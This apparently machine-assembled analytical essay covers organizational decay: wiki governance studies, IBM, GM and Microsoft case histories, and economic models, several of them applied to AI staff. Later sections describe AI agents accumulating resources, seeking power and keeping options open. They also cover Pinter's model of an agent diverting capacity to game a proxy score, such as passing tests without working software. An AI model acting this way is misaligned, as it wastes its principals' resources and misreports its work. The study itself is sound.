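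TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, tested whether Wikipedia was exceptional. They repeated much of the earlier analysis on 740 wikis hosted by Wikia, whose sites cover subjects such as video games and television shows. Like Wikipedia, the average wiki grew and then declined. As the wikis aged, newcomers were less likely to stay, especially if their edits were rejected, and pages about rules became harder to change, particularly for newer members. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, describes similar patterns in other large volunteer projects.

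These wikis started in different years but declined at similar ages, so it is unlikely that Facebook or smartphones caused the pattern by drawing people away, as the Community Data Science Collective points out in *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018). Automated rejection was extremely rare on Wikia, so a wiki can decline without it. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not separate good-faith newcomers from vandals, and their results don't rule out that the wikis declined because they had matured. A wiki about a television series may run out of new episodes to describe, which is closer to losing a market than to internal decay.

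A structural explanation is that governance uses up the attention available for newcomers. The Community Data Science Collective's research plan, *Wikia rises and declines*, proposes that a sudden influx of newcomers leads a community to add rules and impersonal controls. If the community doesn't remove these rules and controls when growth stops, they accumulate until hardly anyone has attention left for newcomers. The plan offers this as a hypothesis to test, and the replication didn't measure how editors divided their attention. Loderer and colleagues make a similar argument about chief executives' limited attention.

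### Michels's iron law among volunteers

Rules can become entrenched without a ruling group, but the German sociologist Robert Michels thought voluntary organizations would develop one. According to his "iron law of oligarchy," a growing organization becomes so complex that a small group of professional leaders gains a monopoly on running it. These leaders then develop their own interest in preserving the organization, and its goals drift away from what its members want.

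Wikis should avoid this more easily than the political parties Michels studied, because they can have any number of administrators at no material cost. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested the law on 683 of the largest Wikia wikis, using complete records from 2004 to April 2010. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. If Michels was right, a wiki should appoint administrators less readily as it gains contributors, and its administrators should do more of the work on pages about rules. They should also undo more edits by experienced members, those whose earlier edits had mostly survived.

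All three predictions held, but the last two effects were small. The regression coefficients imply that when the number of contributors doubled, the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week fell by about 14 percent, while administrators made about 2 percent more edits to pages about rules and undid about 3 percent more edits by experienced members. Shaw and Hill write that a 1 percent increase in contributors raised these two activities by 3 and 5 percent, but their coefficients imply that increases of roughly that size require about 2.7 times as many contributors. They acknowledge that the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week for a typical wiki.

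Older wikis were also usually less likely to add administrators, even with the same number of contributors. A site about Seattle, for example, added none between late 2005 and 2010, although it kept gaining contributors.

The results support the first part of Michels's law better than the second. The fact that an administrator undid an experienced member's edit doesn't show whether he was protecting his position or correcting a mistake. The early leaders may also be good at the job. According to The Signpost, committed early participants and strong shared standards help distinguish the projects that grow from those that don't. If so, studies of large wikis will tend to find influential founders partly because projects without them stayed small.

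### What unpaid people may still want

People can volunteer on a wiki because they enjoy other members' respect, want authority over others or want an article to agree with their politics. Respect and authority are personal interests even without a salary. Long-standing members also have more influence over how a policy is interpreted, which can help them win arguments about articles. Heaberlin and DeDeo mention an essay on people who strictly follow the rules on politeness while violating the rule on neutrality.

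A group may also take over a project for its own ends. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, applies the idea of state capture, in which a minority takes control of a government to serve its personal, ideological or financial interests. It describes self-governing wikis as inherently vulnerable to a similar takeover. Volunteers can leave easily, so opponents of the ruling group may go elsewhere instead of trying to remove it.

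An ideological motive is not clearly a form of personal interest, because a person may sacrifice a great deal to promote a cause. An AI agent could also promote a cause if its training or instructions favored one side of a dispute. Removing the desire for status would not prevent this kind of capture, and copies of the same agent might agree with each other more readily than human administrators do.

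Wikis therefore show that rules and leaders can become entrenched without pay, budgets or pensions. They also give some evidence that rules can persist without selfishness, since links to the early rules can accumulate through ordinary citation. The concentration of power is harder to interpret, because the human administrators may all have cared about status to some degree. Comparing them with AI administrators could help settle whether concern for status explains it, if both worked under the same rules and received credit for keeping good newcomers as well as for removing damage.

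## Case histories of IBM, General Motors and Microsoft

A rigid company's recovery can suggest what had made it rigid. If work speeds up after managers abolish a veto or change how they pay people, the veto or the pay scheme may have been part of the problem. IBM, General Motors (GM) and Microsoft were all notoriously bureaucratic, and all later did well. But each changed many things at once while its market was growing, so it is easier to see how a mechanism worked than how much it mattered.

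### IBM and the right to object

In the 1980s IBM topped a ranking of America's most admired corporations four years in a row (Holmes, 2002). It then lost about $2.8 billion in 1991, $5 billion in 1992 and $8.1 billion in 1993. According to the publisher's description of *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* on LeadershipNow, the causes were IBM's size and insular culture, but also the personal computer, which was changing the market from outside. In April 1993 the board hired Louis Gerstner, who had been running the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco.

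In a passage from his 2002 memoir reproduced by CPS Reading Room (2024), Gerstner wrote that IBM's pursuit of excellence had become an obsession with perfection, and that the resulting checks and approvals made decisions very slow. Employees joked that IBM's products weren't launched but escaped. When Gerstner arrived, IBM announced new mainframes, its large central computers, every four to five years. By the time he wrote the memoir, it announced them every 18 months on average.

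One of these checks was the "non-concur," a formal objection. eWeek describes it as a way for a manager to veto an order from a superior, with a stilted procedure for doing so. Units could also use it to block each other's plans. If a plan needs the consent of *n* units, and each objects to a fraction *p* of plans independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each unit objects to only 5 percent of plans. A plan that affects 10 units then has a 60 percent chance of going ahead, and one that affects 20 units has a 36 percent chance. Each unit approves 95 percent of the plans it reviews, so its managers could sincerely believe that the obstruction comes from elsewhere. The odds are better if the units tend to object to the same bad plans.

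A manager might object to a plan because it threatens her job, lowers her unit's results, or contains a mistake. Gerstner abolished the procedure, so managers lost their veto, whatever their reasons for using it. A company that does this also loses some warnings about real mistakes.

### Keeping IBM together

Gerstner's predecessor, John Akers, had been preparing to divide IBM into largely independent businesses. Gibson (2002), in *Corporate Elephant Trainer Lou Gerstner Takes Center Stage*, reports that Gerstner saw the decision whether to break up the company as his most important. A breakup would have ended the vetoes between units, because separate companies don't need each other's consent. But Gerstner thought large customers wanted one supplier that could make all their equipment work together, so he kept the company whole.

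He also based senior executives' bonuses on the whole company's results instead of those of their own units. Suppose the head of the hardware unit receives 1 percent of its profit. A plan to sell customers another company's machines along with IBM's services would cost her unit $10 million and earn the services unit $30 million. She would lose $100,000, so she would have a reason to block it. If her bonus were instead 0.2 percent of IBM's total profit, she would gain $40,000 from the plan.

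This change gives the executive something close to Olson's encompassing interest, but it weakens her reward for running her own unit well. If she raises her unit's profit by $10 million without affecting other units, she now receives $20,000 instead of $100,000.

Gerstner announced about 35,000 job cuts in July 1993, but IBM later grew. According to MC Press Online's *Gerstner Remembers Lest We Forget?*, the company had 35,000 more employees when he retired in 2002 than when he arrived, and annual profits of $8 billion after eight profitable years in a row. IBM was older and larger than in 1993 but brought out mainframes faster, which suggests that neither age nor size alone had made it slow. However, many of the new employees worked in services, where they would not have delayed a mainframe.

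Some of the improvement had other causes. IBM moved its mainframes to a cheaper chip technology in the mid-1990s, which may have shortened the time between models, and companies spent heavily on computing later in the decade. IBM's $8.9 billion restructuring charge in 1993 also makes the recovery look steeper, because it put the cost of later job cuts and closures into the year people use as the starting point.

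An extract on BookLife disputes the memoir's explanation, arguing that Gerstner succeeded largely by accidentally drawing on an eighty-year-old culture that IBM's founding family had created and that he never understood. If this is right, IBM's age had left it with a useful culture as well as convoluted approvals. eWeek's reviewer thought that the Gerstner who really saved the company was an impatient, sometimes angry man whom the book only hints at. The mainframe intervals are consistent with all of these accounts.

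### The jobs bank and Saturn

In 1984 GM agreed with the United Auto Workers union to create a jobs bank, which paid laid-off workers most of their wages while they waited for other work. Some of the money was delayed payment for the union's acceptance of job-cutting technology as part of the bargain, so the payments were not purely a rent, even though the workers were producing nothing for GM.

The jobs bank, which lasted until early 2009, also gave managers a reason to build cars at a loss. Suppose a car sells for $15,000 and requires $13,000 in parts and $3,000 in wages. GM would lose $1,000 by building it, but if it had to pay idle workers 95 percent of their wages, it would lose $2,850 by not building it. A selfless plant manager or an AI agent with the same contract would therefore have kept producing unprofitable cars, even though this might look like empire building.

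GM set up Saturn in 1985 as an attempt to start again without its old rules. Saturn was a separate subsidiary with its own plant in Tennessee and its own union agreement, which had fewer job categories and gave workers a say in decisions. It sold its first cars in 1990. GM later took back much of the control over Saturn's engineering, and in 2004 the plant's workers voted to return to the national union contract. GM closed the brand after a sale fell through in 2009.

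Saturn had its own work rules but not its own money, so it had to compete with GM's other divisions for investment whenever it needed a new model. Those divisions had their own models to replace and may have kept investment from Saturn, as theories of coalitions inside firms would predict. GM may also have had a good reason to hold back, because Saturn had been very expensive to set up and sold small cars with thin profit margins.

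### Bankruptcy as a clearing of claims

GM lost $30.9 billion in 2008, according to a figure cited in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016). It filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. The court let a new, government-backed company buy the assets it wanted without taking on most of the old debts, and the sale closed on July 10. The old shareholders lost their entire investment, and bondholders had to exchange their loans for a minority stake in the new company. GM also dropped several brands and many dealers.

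This is about as close as a company can come to the upheaval that Olson thought would clear away coalitions. GM returned to profit in 2010 and sold 9.9 million vehicles worldwide in 2014. Part of that improvement came from a recovering market, since American sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers rose from about 10.4 million in 2009 to 16.5 million in 2014. But the old company would still have had to pay the debts that the new one left behind.

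Most of the claims GM shed belonged to people outside its management, so AI staff would have faced them too. Canceling them did not change how GM's engineers and lawyers made decisions, as became clear in 2014.

### The ignition switch

In February 2014 GM began recalling cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because a jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch off while the car was moving. This stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags, so they would not inflate in a crash. By the end of March the recall covered 2.19 million vehicles in the United States. Jennings and Trautman put the number of deaths attributed to the switch at 100 or more.

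GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, he told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM's engineers had known about the stalling since the cars went into production. They did not realize that the airbags would fail too, so they did not consider the stalling a safety problem and debated in various committees whether a repair was worth the cost.

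Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes one of these committees, VAPIR. In February 2005 GM told its dealers, but not the public, that drivers should take unnecessary items off their key chains. On March 1 engineers presented two "best solutions" to VAPIR, neither of which improved the switch itself. VAPIR brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they would notice when a problem in one part affected another, but its members did not discover the switch's connection with the airbags.

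The way GM assigned costs discouraged repairs. According to a passage of the report quoted by Jennings and Trautman, managers who wanted a change to their vehicle that also affected other vehicles became responsible for the costs in those vehicles too. Suppose four models share a part, and GM makes 250,000 of each. A better part costs $1 more per car and saves $1.50 in later repairs, so GM would gain $500,000. The budget of a manager in charge of one model is a local objective, like the perfume manager's profit target, so she will reject the better part if she has to answer for the full $1 million but gets credit only for the $375,000 saved on her own model.

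It was also hard to tell who was responsible. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod," in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing, and the "GM salute," with arms crossed and fingers pointing at others. According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, Valukas wrote that the switch went through an "astonishing number of committees," but he could not work out who had made the decisions.

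GM's problem was nearly the reverse of IBM's, where somebody had to object to stop a proposal. A proposal at GM could fail without anyone refusing it. Abolishing vetoes would not have helped GM much, because nobody there had a duty to decide by a certain date. AI agents could reproduce this failure if each were told to review a problem and pass it on but none had to resolve it.

### Habits that survived, and how old they were

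The delays continued after the bankruptcy. By 2011 GM's staff knew that airbags were failing in Cobalts and that the switch might be the cause, and outside lawyers had warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages. Yet the investigation made little progress until 2013, when an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found that they were different. GM then took another ten months to order the recall.

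GM's new board had not changed this. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*, summarizing a New York Times article, reports that the reorganized company's directors rarely discussed safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality.

Personal interest also played a part. The engineer who approved the original switch authorized a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number, so investigators could not understand why later cars had fewer accidents. He told them he had never changed the switch. He may have been protecting himself, although Jennings and Trautman note that in 2005 he had asked a GM committee to change the switch and it had refused. His concealment explains some of the confusion after 2006, but not why the committees failed to act in 2004 and 2005.

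The report attributes overwork and poorer quality partly to cost-cutting that reduced staff, especially in engineering, in the years before the bankruptcy. Bureaucratic companies often cut jobs to rescue themselves, but overworked engineers have less time to ask how a stall might affect an airbag.

GM's slow response to the switch may have been an established habit rather than a late stage of decline. Jennings and Trautman describe similar behavior over the Corvair, which GM introduced in 1959. By 1963 GM had received hundreds of complaints about the car's handling. It corrected the problem in later models but did not recall the earlier cars or notify their owners. Complaints about GM's committees were also familiar by 1988, when Ross Perot, a former director, said that a GM employee who saw a snake would hire a consultant on snakes and then form a committee.

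Critics disputed Valukas's account. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety argued that he had left out evidence that GM's top managers did regard engine stalling as a safety defect, and that his report amounted to a corporate defense against criminal charges. If so, the delay resulted more from deliberate choices by top managers than from committees in which nobody took responsibility. At a hearing that the House Energy and Commerce Committee published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette objected that the report did not fully explain how GM's culture had developed.

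Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, who had spent her whole career at the company, told employees that some colleagues had condoned "bureaucratic processes that avoided accountability," according to Automotive World. GM dismissed 15 people, but Barra and Valukas agreed at the House hearing that the habit of nodding and doing nothing extended beyond those 15 (Geier, 2014). In 2015 GM forfeited $900 million to settle criminal charges.

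GM also set up a fund for crash victims and their families. Its administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015) that the fund would treat accidents before and after the bankruptcy alike. GM had to waive the distinction between them because a bankruptcy that clears old claims can also cut off people with just grievances.

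### Forced ranking at Microsoft

Microsoft's best-known internal problem was a method of rating employees called stack ranking. Managers scored their staff from 1 to 5 and had to rate a small percentage as underperformers (Miller, 2013, *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate*). In a 2012 Vanity Fair article quoted by Gruber (2012), the journalist Kurt Eichenwald wrote that on a team of ten, two people would get a great review, seven a mediocre one and one a bad one, however good they all were.

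Such a curve is wrong for many small teams even if it is right for the company as a whole. Suppose a tenth of all employees are poor performers and are distributed among teams at random. A team of ten then has exactly one poor performer 39 percent of the time, none 35 percent of the time, and more than one 26 percent of the time.

The curve also penalizes cooperation. Suppose the ten are equally good, and each of the two great reviews brings a $20,000 bonus. Everyone has a 20 percent chance of getting one, so each person's expected bonus is $4,000. If one of them helps a colleague so much that she is certain to get a great review, the remaining nine compete for the other one. The helper's expected bonus falls to about $2,200, even if his help was worth millions to Microsoft.

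A former Microsoft developer told Eichenwald that employees competed with each other instead of with other companies, according to East Idaho News' *Microsoft Revamps Employee Evaluation*. Every current and former employee Eichenwald interviewed called stack ranking the company's most destructive process. Stephen Toulouse, who had worked at Microsoft for 18 years, told GeekWire that it was demoralizing to exceed every goal and still lose out to someone in the same group.

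Eichenwald's Vanity Fair article reports the opinions of people who agreed to talk about Microsoft's failures, many of whom had left the company. A writer in No Jitter, who had not yet read the whole article, objected that it reportedly dwelt on mistakes and skipped successes. Microsoft's annual revenue rose from about $28 billion in 2002 to $74 billion in 2012, so stack ranking did not stop the business from growing, although it may have kept the company from developing some products.

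Microsoft ended the practice in November 2013. Its head of human resources, Lisa Brummel, told GeekWire that a forced distribution did not suit the teamwork the company wanted after reorganizing its divisions that year. The new reviews covered employees' own work, how much they used other people's ideas, and how much they contributed to other people's success.

Managers still had a fixed budget for raises and bonuses, so a dollar for one employee was still a dollar less for the others. But a manager could now reward the helper in the example. Managers also had more discretion, which gave employees more reason to flatter them, one of the influence costs that a fixed curve can limit.

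The rivalry arose because the curve was a badly designed target and because employees wanted the bonus. AI agents would have no use for a bonus, but an agent whose score depended on outranking other agents would have the same reason to withhold help.

### Fewer layers under Nadella

Microsoft ended stack ranking three months before Satya Nadella became chief executive in February 2014, so he can't take credit for that change. That July he announced up to 18,000 job cuts, most of them in the phone business Microsoft had just bought from Nokia, and promised fewer layers of management. Annual revenue grew from $87 billion in fiscal 2014 to $282 billion in fiscal 2025. Over the same years, the market for cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) grew enormously, and Microsoft was a major supplier. Better cooperation may have helped the company take advantage of that growth, but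 there is no way to tell from revenue how much it helped.

Microsoft cut about 6,000 jobs in May 2025 and 9,000 in July, again partly to reduce layers of management. The number of managers and layers depends on how many people report to each manager. If everyone except the chief executive has one boss and each boss has *s* direct reports, a company of *N* people needs about N/s managers. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in June 2025. With six reports per manager, it would need 38,000 managers in seven layers, counting the chief executive, compared with 22,800 in six layers if each had ten.

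In this example, Microsoft would have to remove about 15,000 management posts to lose a single layer. It cut about that many jobs in the two rounds, but many belonged to software engineers, and some of the cuts probably had more to do with paying for AI data centers than with bureaucracy. Microsoft was again trying to remove layers eleven years after Nadella's promise, which suggests that layers return as a company grows, much as new rules replace repealed ones.

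AI agents might work with fewer layers of management if one agent could supervise hundreds of others. But if agents had to report through a chain of supervisors, each supervisor could delay or distort information, whatever its motives.

### The levers and the causes they act on

Several changes recur across these companies, though none was equally important in all three. The table groups them by the cause each mainly acts on.

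| Change | Examples | Main cause it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside threat | IBM's losses, GM's shortage of cash | Personal interest |
| New leader | IBM in 1993, Microsoft in 2014 | Personal interest |
| New basis for pay or reviews | IBM's bonuses, Microsoft's reviews | Local objectives |
| Removed vetoes or layers | IBM's non-concur, Microsoft's job cuts | Structure |
| Canceled claims | GM's bankruptcy | Outsiders' interests |

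An outside threat makes people accept losses they would otherwise resist, because the alternative is losing their jobs. AI staff would not need such a threat to accept changes, but their owners might need one to make them. GM's board and creditors tolerated its obligations for decades before the company ran out of cash, and the owners of an AI organization could be just as slow to rewrite a profitable system.

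A new leader helps if the old one is protecting allies or past decisions. The new leader needn't come from outside. Satya Nadella had worked at Microsoft for more than twenty years before he became its chief executive. Replacing an AI manager would be easy, but it would achieve little if the new agent had the same instructions and was scored the same way as the old one.

The changes to bonuses and approvals apply most directly to AI staff. Someone would still have to choose scores that reward agents for helping other units, and to limit how many agents can block a plan.

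### Companies that tried the same things and failed

These companies became famous because they recovered, so a list of what they have in common can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 companies in crisis hire a new chief executive, and a fifth of the 100 recover whatever they do. About 18 of the 20 recoveries and 72 of the 80 failures will then have a new leader, which is 90 percent of each group. A writer who studied only the recoveries might wrongly conclude that hiring a new leader works.

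Some companies failed despite having an outside threat and a new leader. The photography company Kodak hired an outsider from Motorola as chief executive in 1993, the year IBM hired Gerstner, and went bankrupt in 2012. Digital Equipment, one of IBM's main competitors, replaced its founder in 1992 and cut tens of thousands of jobs before Compaq bought it in 1998. Demand for both companies' main products also collapsed, which may have mattered more than any internal factor.

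The evidence about motives is uneven too. Gerstner and Nadella both wrote books about the changes they led, and a chief executive has an incentive to describe the company he inherited as worse than it was. Few of the IBM managers who used the non-concur published their side. GM is the best documented of the three because investigators could read its emails and question its staff, but they investigated only after people had died. A fairer test would start with every large company that made a loss in a given year, record which ones removed vetoes or changed their pay schemes, and only then check which recovered.

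## Theoretical models of organizations with unselfish staff

IBM, General Motors and Microsoft all employed people with careers to protect, so their histories can't show how the companies would have fared with staff who wanted nothing for themselves. Theorists can assume such staff and work out what they would do. Their models and arguments give several reasons why unselfish staff might still ask for too much, neglect useful work or coordinate badly. Most describe an organization at a single moment, so they explain bloat better than decay with age.

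### Officials who want resources for a cause

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), by the economist Anthony Downs, sorts officials into five types by their motives. Downs published the full theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Two of the types are purely self-interested. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want security and convenience. The other three combine self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, as the American officer Billy Mitchell was to military airplanes. Advocates are loyal to a broader function or organization, such as naval warfare or Harvard University, and statesmen are loyal to society as a whole.

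An advocate judges proposals impartially within her own organization but takes its side against outsiders. The head of a navy might close a wasteful shipyard to pay for better ships, then use the same arguments to ask for the army's money. She would do this even if a larger navy brought her no extra pay or prestige.

Downs assumed that zealots also seek power for its own sake and that even statesmen enjoy having influence, so his theory doesn't isolate the effect of loyalty. It does explain why removing the selfish motive might not reduce what officials ask for.

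Downs argued that turf wars can have an unselfish cause. A bureau's struggle to expand its territory can be a rational defense against other agencies' uncoordinated decisions, even if it looks like petty jealousy. An AI agent in charge of deliveries might likewise want control of the warehouse because it can't keep its schedule if the warehouse changes its hours without warning.

According to Downs, bureaus learn to be more efficient as they age, but they also develop more rules, take on more functions and become harder to change. Some of this depends on the personal interests of staff. In *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, Kling explains that a fast-growing organization attracts climbers, and that conservers, who want security, come to dominate when growth slows. AI staff with no wish for security would not become conservers, but they might still resist change. Downs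 considered inertia a rational response to most proposals because changing a large organization's behavior is so expensive.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

A zealot's budget requests are partly instrumental resource accumulation, which means gathering budget, staff, computing power or influence because they help with almost any goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even AI systems with harmless goals would tend to accumulate resources this way. He called such tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

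The drives Omohundro discussed include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. An agent with both drives would not keep idle staff, so its excess would look more like the surplus output of Niskanen's bureau.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarizes his view that time, space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal because they can provide more hardware, backups or protection.

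How much money an agent would accumulate depends on whether it has to account for the cost. Suppose an agent is certain to fail at a task if it has no money, and each additional $1 million halves its chance of failure. Success is worth $10 million to the company. The third million raises the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, which is worth $1.25 million, but the fourth raises it by only 6.25 points, which is worth $625,000. The company should therefore stop at $3 million. An agent scored only on success would want the fourth million and even the tenth, because each makes success slightly more likely and costs the agent nothing.

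*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a theorem about a related tendency. In environments with certain symmetries, the best plan for most possible goals is to keep more options open. The theorem extends the counting in a simple case. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room from which an agent can reach any of three others. If the agent is equally likely to prefer each of the four outcomes, the second door is the better choice three times out of four. A larger budget usually gives an agent more options, while being shut down leaves it with fewer.

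The theorem concerns the best plan for each of a wide range of possible goals. It does not establish which goals an agent would acquire in training or whether the agent would follow the best plan. A company also assigns particular goals instead of drawing them at random.

Two philosophers have questioned how much follows from arguments like these. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational choice would favor leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's desires and keeping more choices open, but found no general tendency to acquire resources. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, raised five challenges to the leading theorems. He argues in part that power may be useful for many goals without agents being likely to pursue it, let alone disempower humanity in the process.

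Both were mainly concerned with whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but budget bloat requires much less. An agent will ask for a spare million if the money might help its score and the score doesn't include the cost. A tendency to leave less to chance, which Gallow did find, could be enough to cause such requests.

### How safety margins add up

Suppose an organization has ten units, each devoted to its mission. Each needs an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. To be about 98 percent sure of not running out, each unit asks for two standard deviations above the average, or $14 million. The ten requests total $140 million, which is $40 million more than the units need on average, even though none of them is greedy.

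A shared reserve would be cheaper, because the units seldom all need extra money in the same year. If their needs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 2√10, or about $6.3 million. The organization could be equally sure of covering its total costs with

100 + 2 × 6.3 = $112.6 million.

The separate margins tie up another $27.4 million. With *n* similar units, they cost √n times as much as a shared margin, so the problem grows with the number of units. A shared margin would save nothing if all the units always needed extra money at the same time, for example because of a general rise in prices.

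Managers above the units can add their own margins. If divisions and then headquarters each add 5 percent because neither knows how much padding the requests already contain, the total rises from $140 million to about $154 million. Downs expected distortions to accumulate in this way as information passes through more levels of a hierarchy, though his officials also had selfish reasons to distort it.

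An auditor would have trouble telling caution from greed, because both can lead to underspending. The units in the example would spend less than their budgets in about 98 percent of years. Glaser and colleagues also found frequent underspending at a real conglomerate, where managers may have wanted a reserve for their own comfort or feared leaving work unfinished.

So far, this explains why an organization might be bloated from its first year. Bloat would increase with age if units raised their margins after a shortage but did not lower them after a surplus. At the original margins, at least one of the ten units runs out of money about one year in five, so there would often be a recent shortage to justify a larger request. Surpluses are much more common, but a manager is less likely to investigate them.

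A shared reserve would stop this only if the units could rely on it. An agent scored on its own task would prefer a private margin, since another unit might use up the reserve first. Lowering each unit's score according to how much money it holds would give the agent a reason to ask for less.

### Olson's calculation with a score instead of an income

An agent that pads its budget, like Olson's coalitions, ignores a cost that falls on others. In his condition, *G* > *sL*, the gain *G* could be an increase in an agent's score rather than income, and *s* would then be the share of the organization's loss, *L*, that lowers the score.

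Olson wrote about people, so applying his calculation to AI agents is an inference. It suggests that an agent scored only on its own task would be less restrained than a selfish employee. An employee with no shares in the company may still lose his job if it goes bankrupt, so his *s* is small but positive. If the agent's score includes none of the damage to other units, its *s* is zero, and no loss to them, however large, would lower its score. The agent might still hold back for other reasons, such as an instruction to avoid harming the company.

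A better score restores some restraint. Suppose it gives weight *v* to the organization's total result and 1 − v to the agent's own task. The agent's score then rises whenever

(1 − v)G > vL, which is the same as L < G(1 − v)/v.

If *v* is 1 percent, the agent will accept a loss of up to 99 times its own gain. At 10 percent the limit falls to nine times, and at 50 percent the loss can't exceed the gain. Only an agent scored entirely on the total result would reject every loss.

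That is hard to do in practice because one purchasing agent among thousands barely affects a company's annual profit, so the agent's designers could not easily tell from the profit whether it had bought the right parts. Gerstner's companywide bonuses at IBM weakened the reward for a manager's own work in the same way. Developers typically train AI agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers they serve, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists.

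AI agents might also form coalitions more easily than people, because they might have no reason to free ride. If a thousand agents all received the same group score, and the effort each one made didn't lower it, none would gain by leaving the work to the rest. This is also an inference, but it implies that AI staff might organize in large groups where people would not.

### An agent that divides its effort

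In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the economist Gabor Pinter models an agent that cares about its firm's profit but also about something the owner doesn't value. The firm gives the agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorized task that raises a proxy score. For example, a coding agent might work on getting its software to pass a test without making the software do what the firm needs.

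The agent chooses *b* to maximize

mΠ(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

The first part is the profit, Π, from the capacity left for useful work, multiplied by *m*, the share of profit the firm expects to keep. The second part is the proxy score, weighted by *ψ*. The smaller the positive number *b₀* is, the faster further diversion becomes less rewarding.

The agent stops diverting capacity when another unit would be worth the same in either use:

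mπ = ψ/(b₀ + b), which gives b = ψ/(mπ) − b₀.

Here *π* is the additional profit from one more unit of useful capacity.

Let *ψ* be 30, *π* be 2 and *b₀* be 5, and suppose the firm has 100 units of capacity. If it expects to keep all its profit, *m* is 1 and the agent diverts 10 units. Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a disaster that destroys 80 percent of every firm's income. The firm then expects to keep 80 percent of its profit on average, so *m* is 0.8 and the agent diverts 13.75 units. Diversion rises because useful work has become less rewarding, while the disaster doesn't reduce the proxy score.

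The same formula shows that a flawed objective does not always lead to bad behavior. If *m* is 1 and *ψ* is 10 or less, the agent diverts nothing, because diverting even the first unit would reduce profit by more than it raised the proxy score.

The example simplifies by holding *π* constant. In Pinter's full model, when agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less use for employees and wages fall. Cheaper labor and scarcer AI work make each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable. This raises *π* and limits diversion, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. If *π* rose from 2 to 2.1 in the example, diversion would be about 12.9 units instead of 13.75.

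However, diversion can also make a disaster more likely, for example when one firm's agents damage systems that others use. The higher risk makes useful work less rewarding, which leads to more diversion. With one set of parameters, Pinter finds three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. Identical agents with identical scores could therefore behave well in one economy and badly in another, depending on how much diversion they expected from everyone else.

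Pinter also asked four language models for plausible parameter values and collected 12 sets of answers. The central estimates imply that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity. However, the answers already included a low level of diversion before any effect of common risk, so this result mostly reflects the models' guesses.

A local objective causes the diversion in this model, which would stop if the agent valued only profit. Pinter assumes that the owner knows about the proxy score but can't remove it. In an extension, owners can pay for checks that reduce the score's weight, such as hidden software tests. The checks are less effective when every firm uses them, because useful production and wages rise, which makes additional AI work less profitable. Moving a little money from computing capacity to checking would still reduce diversion without lowering useful output.

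Age plays no role in most of the analysis. In a multi-period version, a disaster reduces the AI capacity that firms can afford, which strengthens price discipline and lowers diversion. Firms then gradually rebuild their capacity. This resembles Olson's claim that upheaval brings a period of better performance, but here diversion falls because capacity is scarce, not because coalitions have broken up.

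### How large a firm of copies could grow

Coordination can limit an organization even if its staff all have sensible targets. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in a 1972 book, studies groups whose members want the same thing but know different things. Such a group still has to combine its information. If an agent can combine two reports at a time, combining 1,000 reports takes at least 10 rounds and combining a million takes at least 20, however many agents work in parallel.

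Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, ask what such difficulties imply for the size of a firm. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of *n* workers is

L × e^(φn/(1 + n)) × (1 + n)^(y − 1).

The workers can be people or AI agents. *L* is their competence at the tasks themselves, *φ* is the strength of the gains from dividing up the work, and *y* is their average ability to coordinate. The middle term grows quickly at first and then levels off, because a small team gains more from further specialization than a large one. If *y* is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows and workers spend more of their attention coordinating with each other.

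Output per worker is highest when the next worker's contribution to specialization just balances the extra coordination cost. This gives a best size of

n = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

With *φ* at 1.75 and *y* at 0.75, the best size is 6. Twelve such workers would do only about 4 percent better in two firms of six than in one firm of twelve. If *y* were 0.97, the best size would be about 57. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so making every worker twice as good at the tasks would double output without changing the best size.

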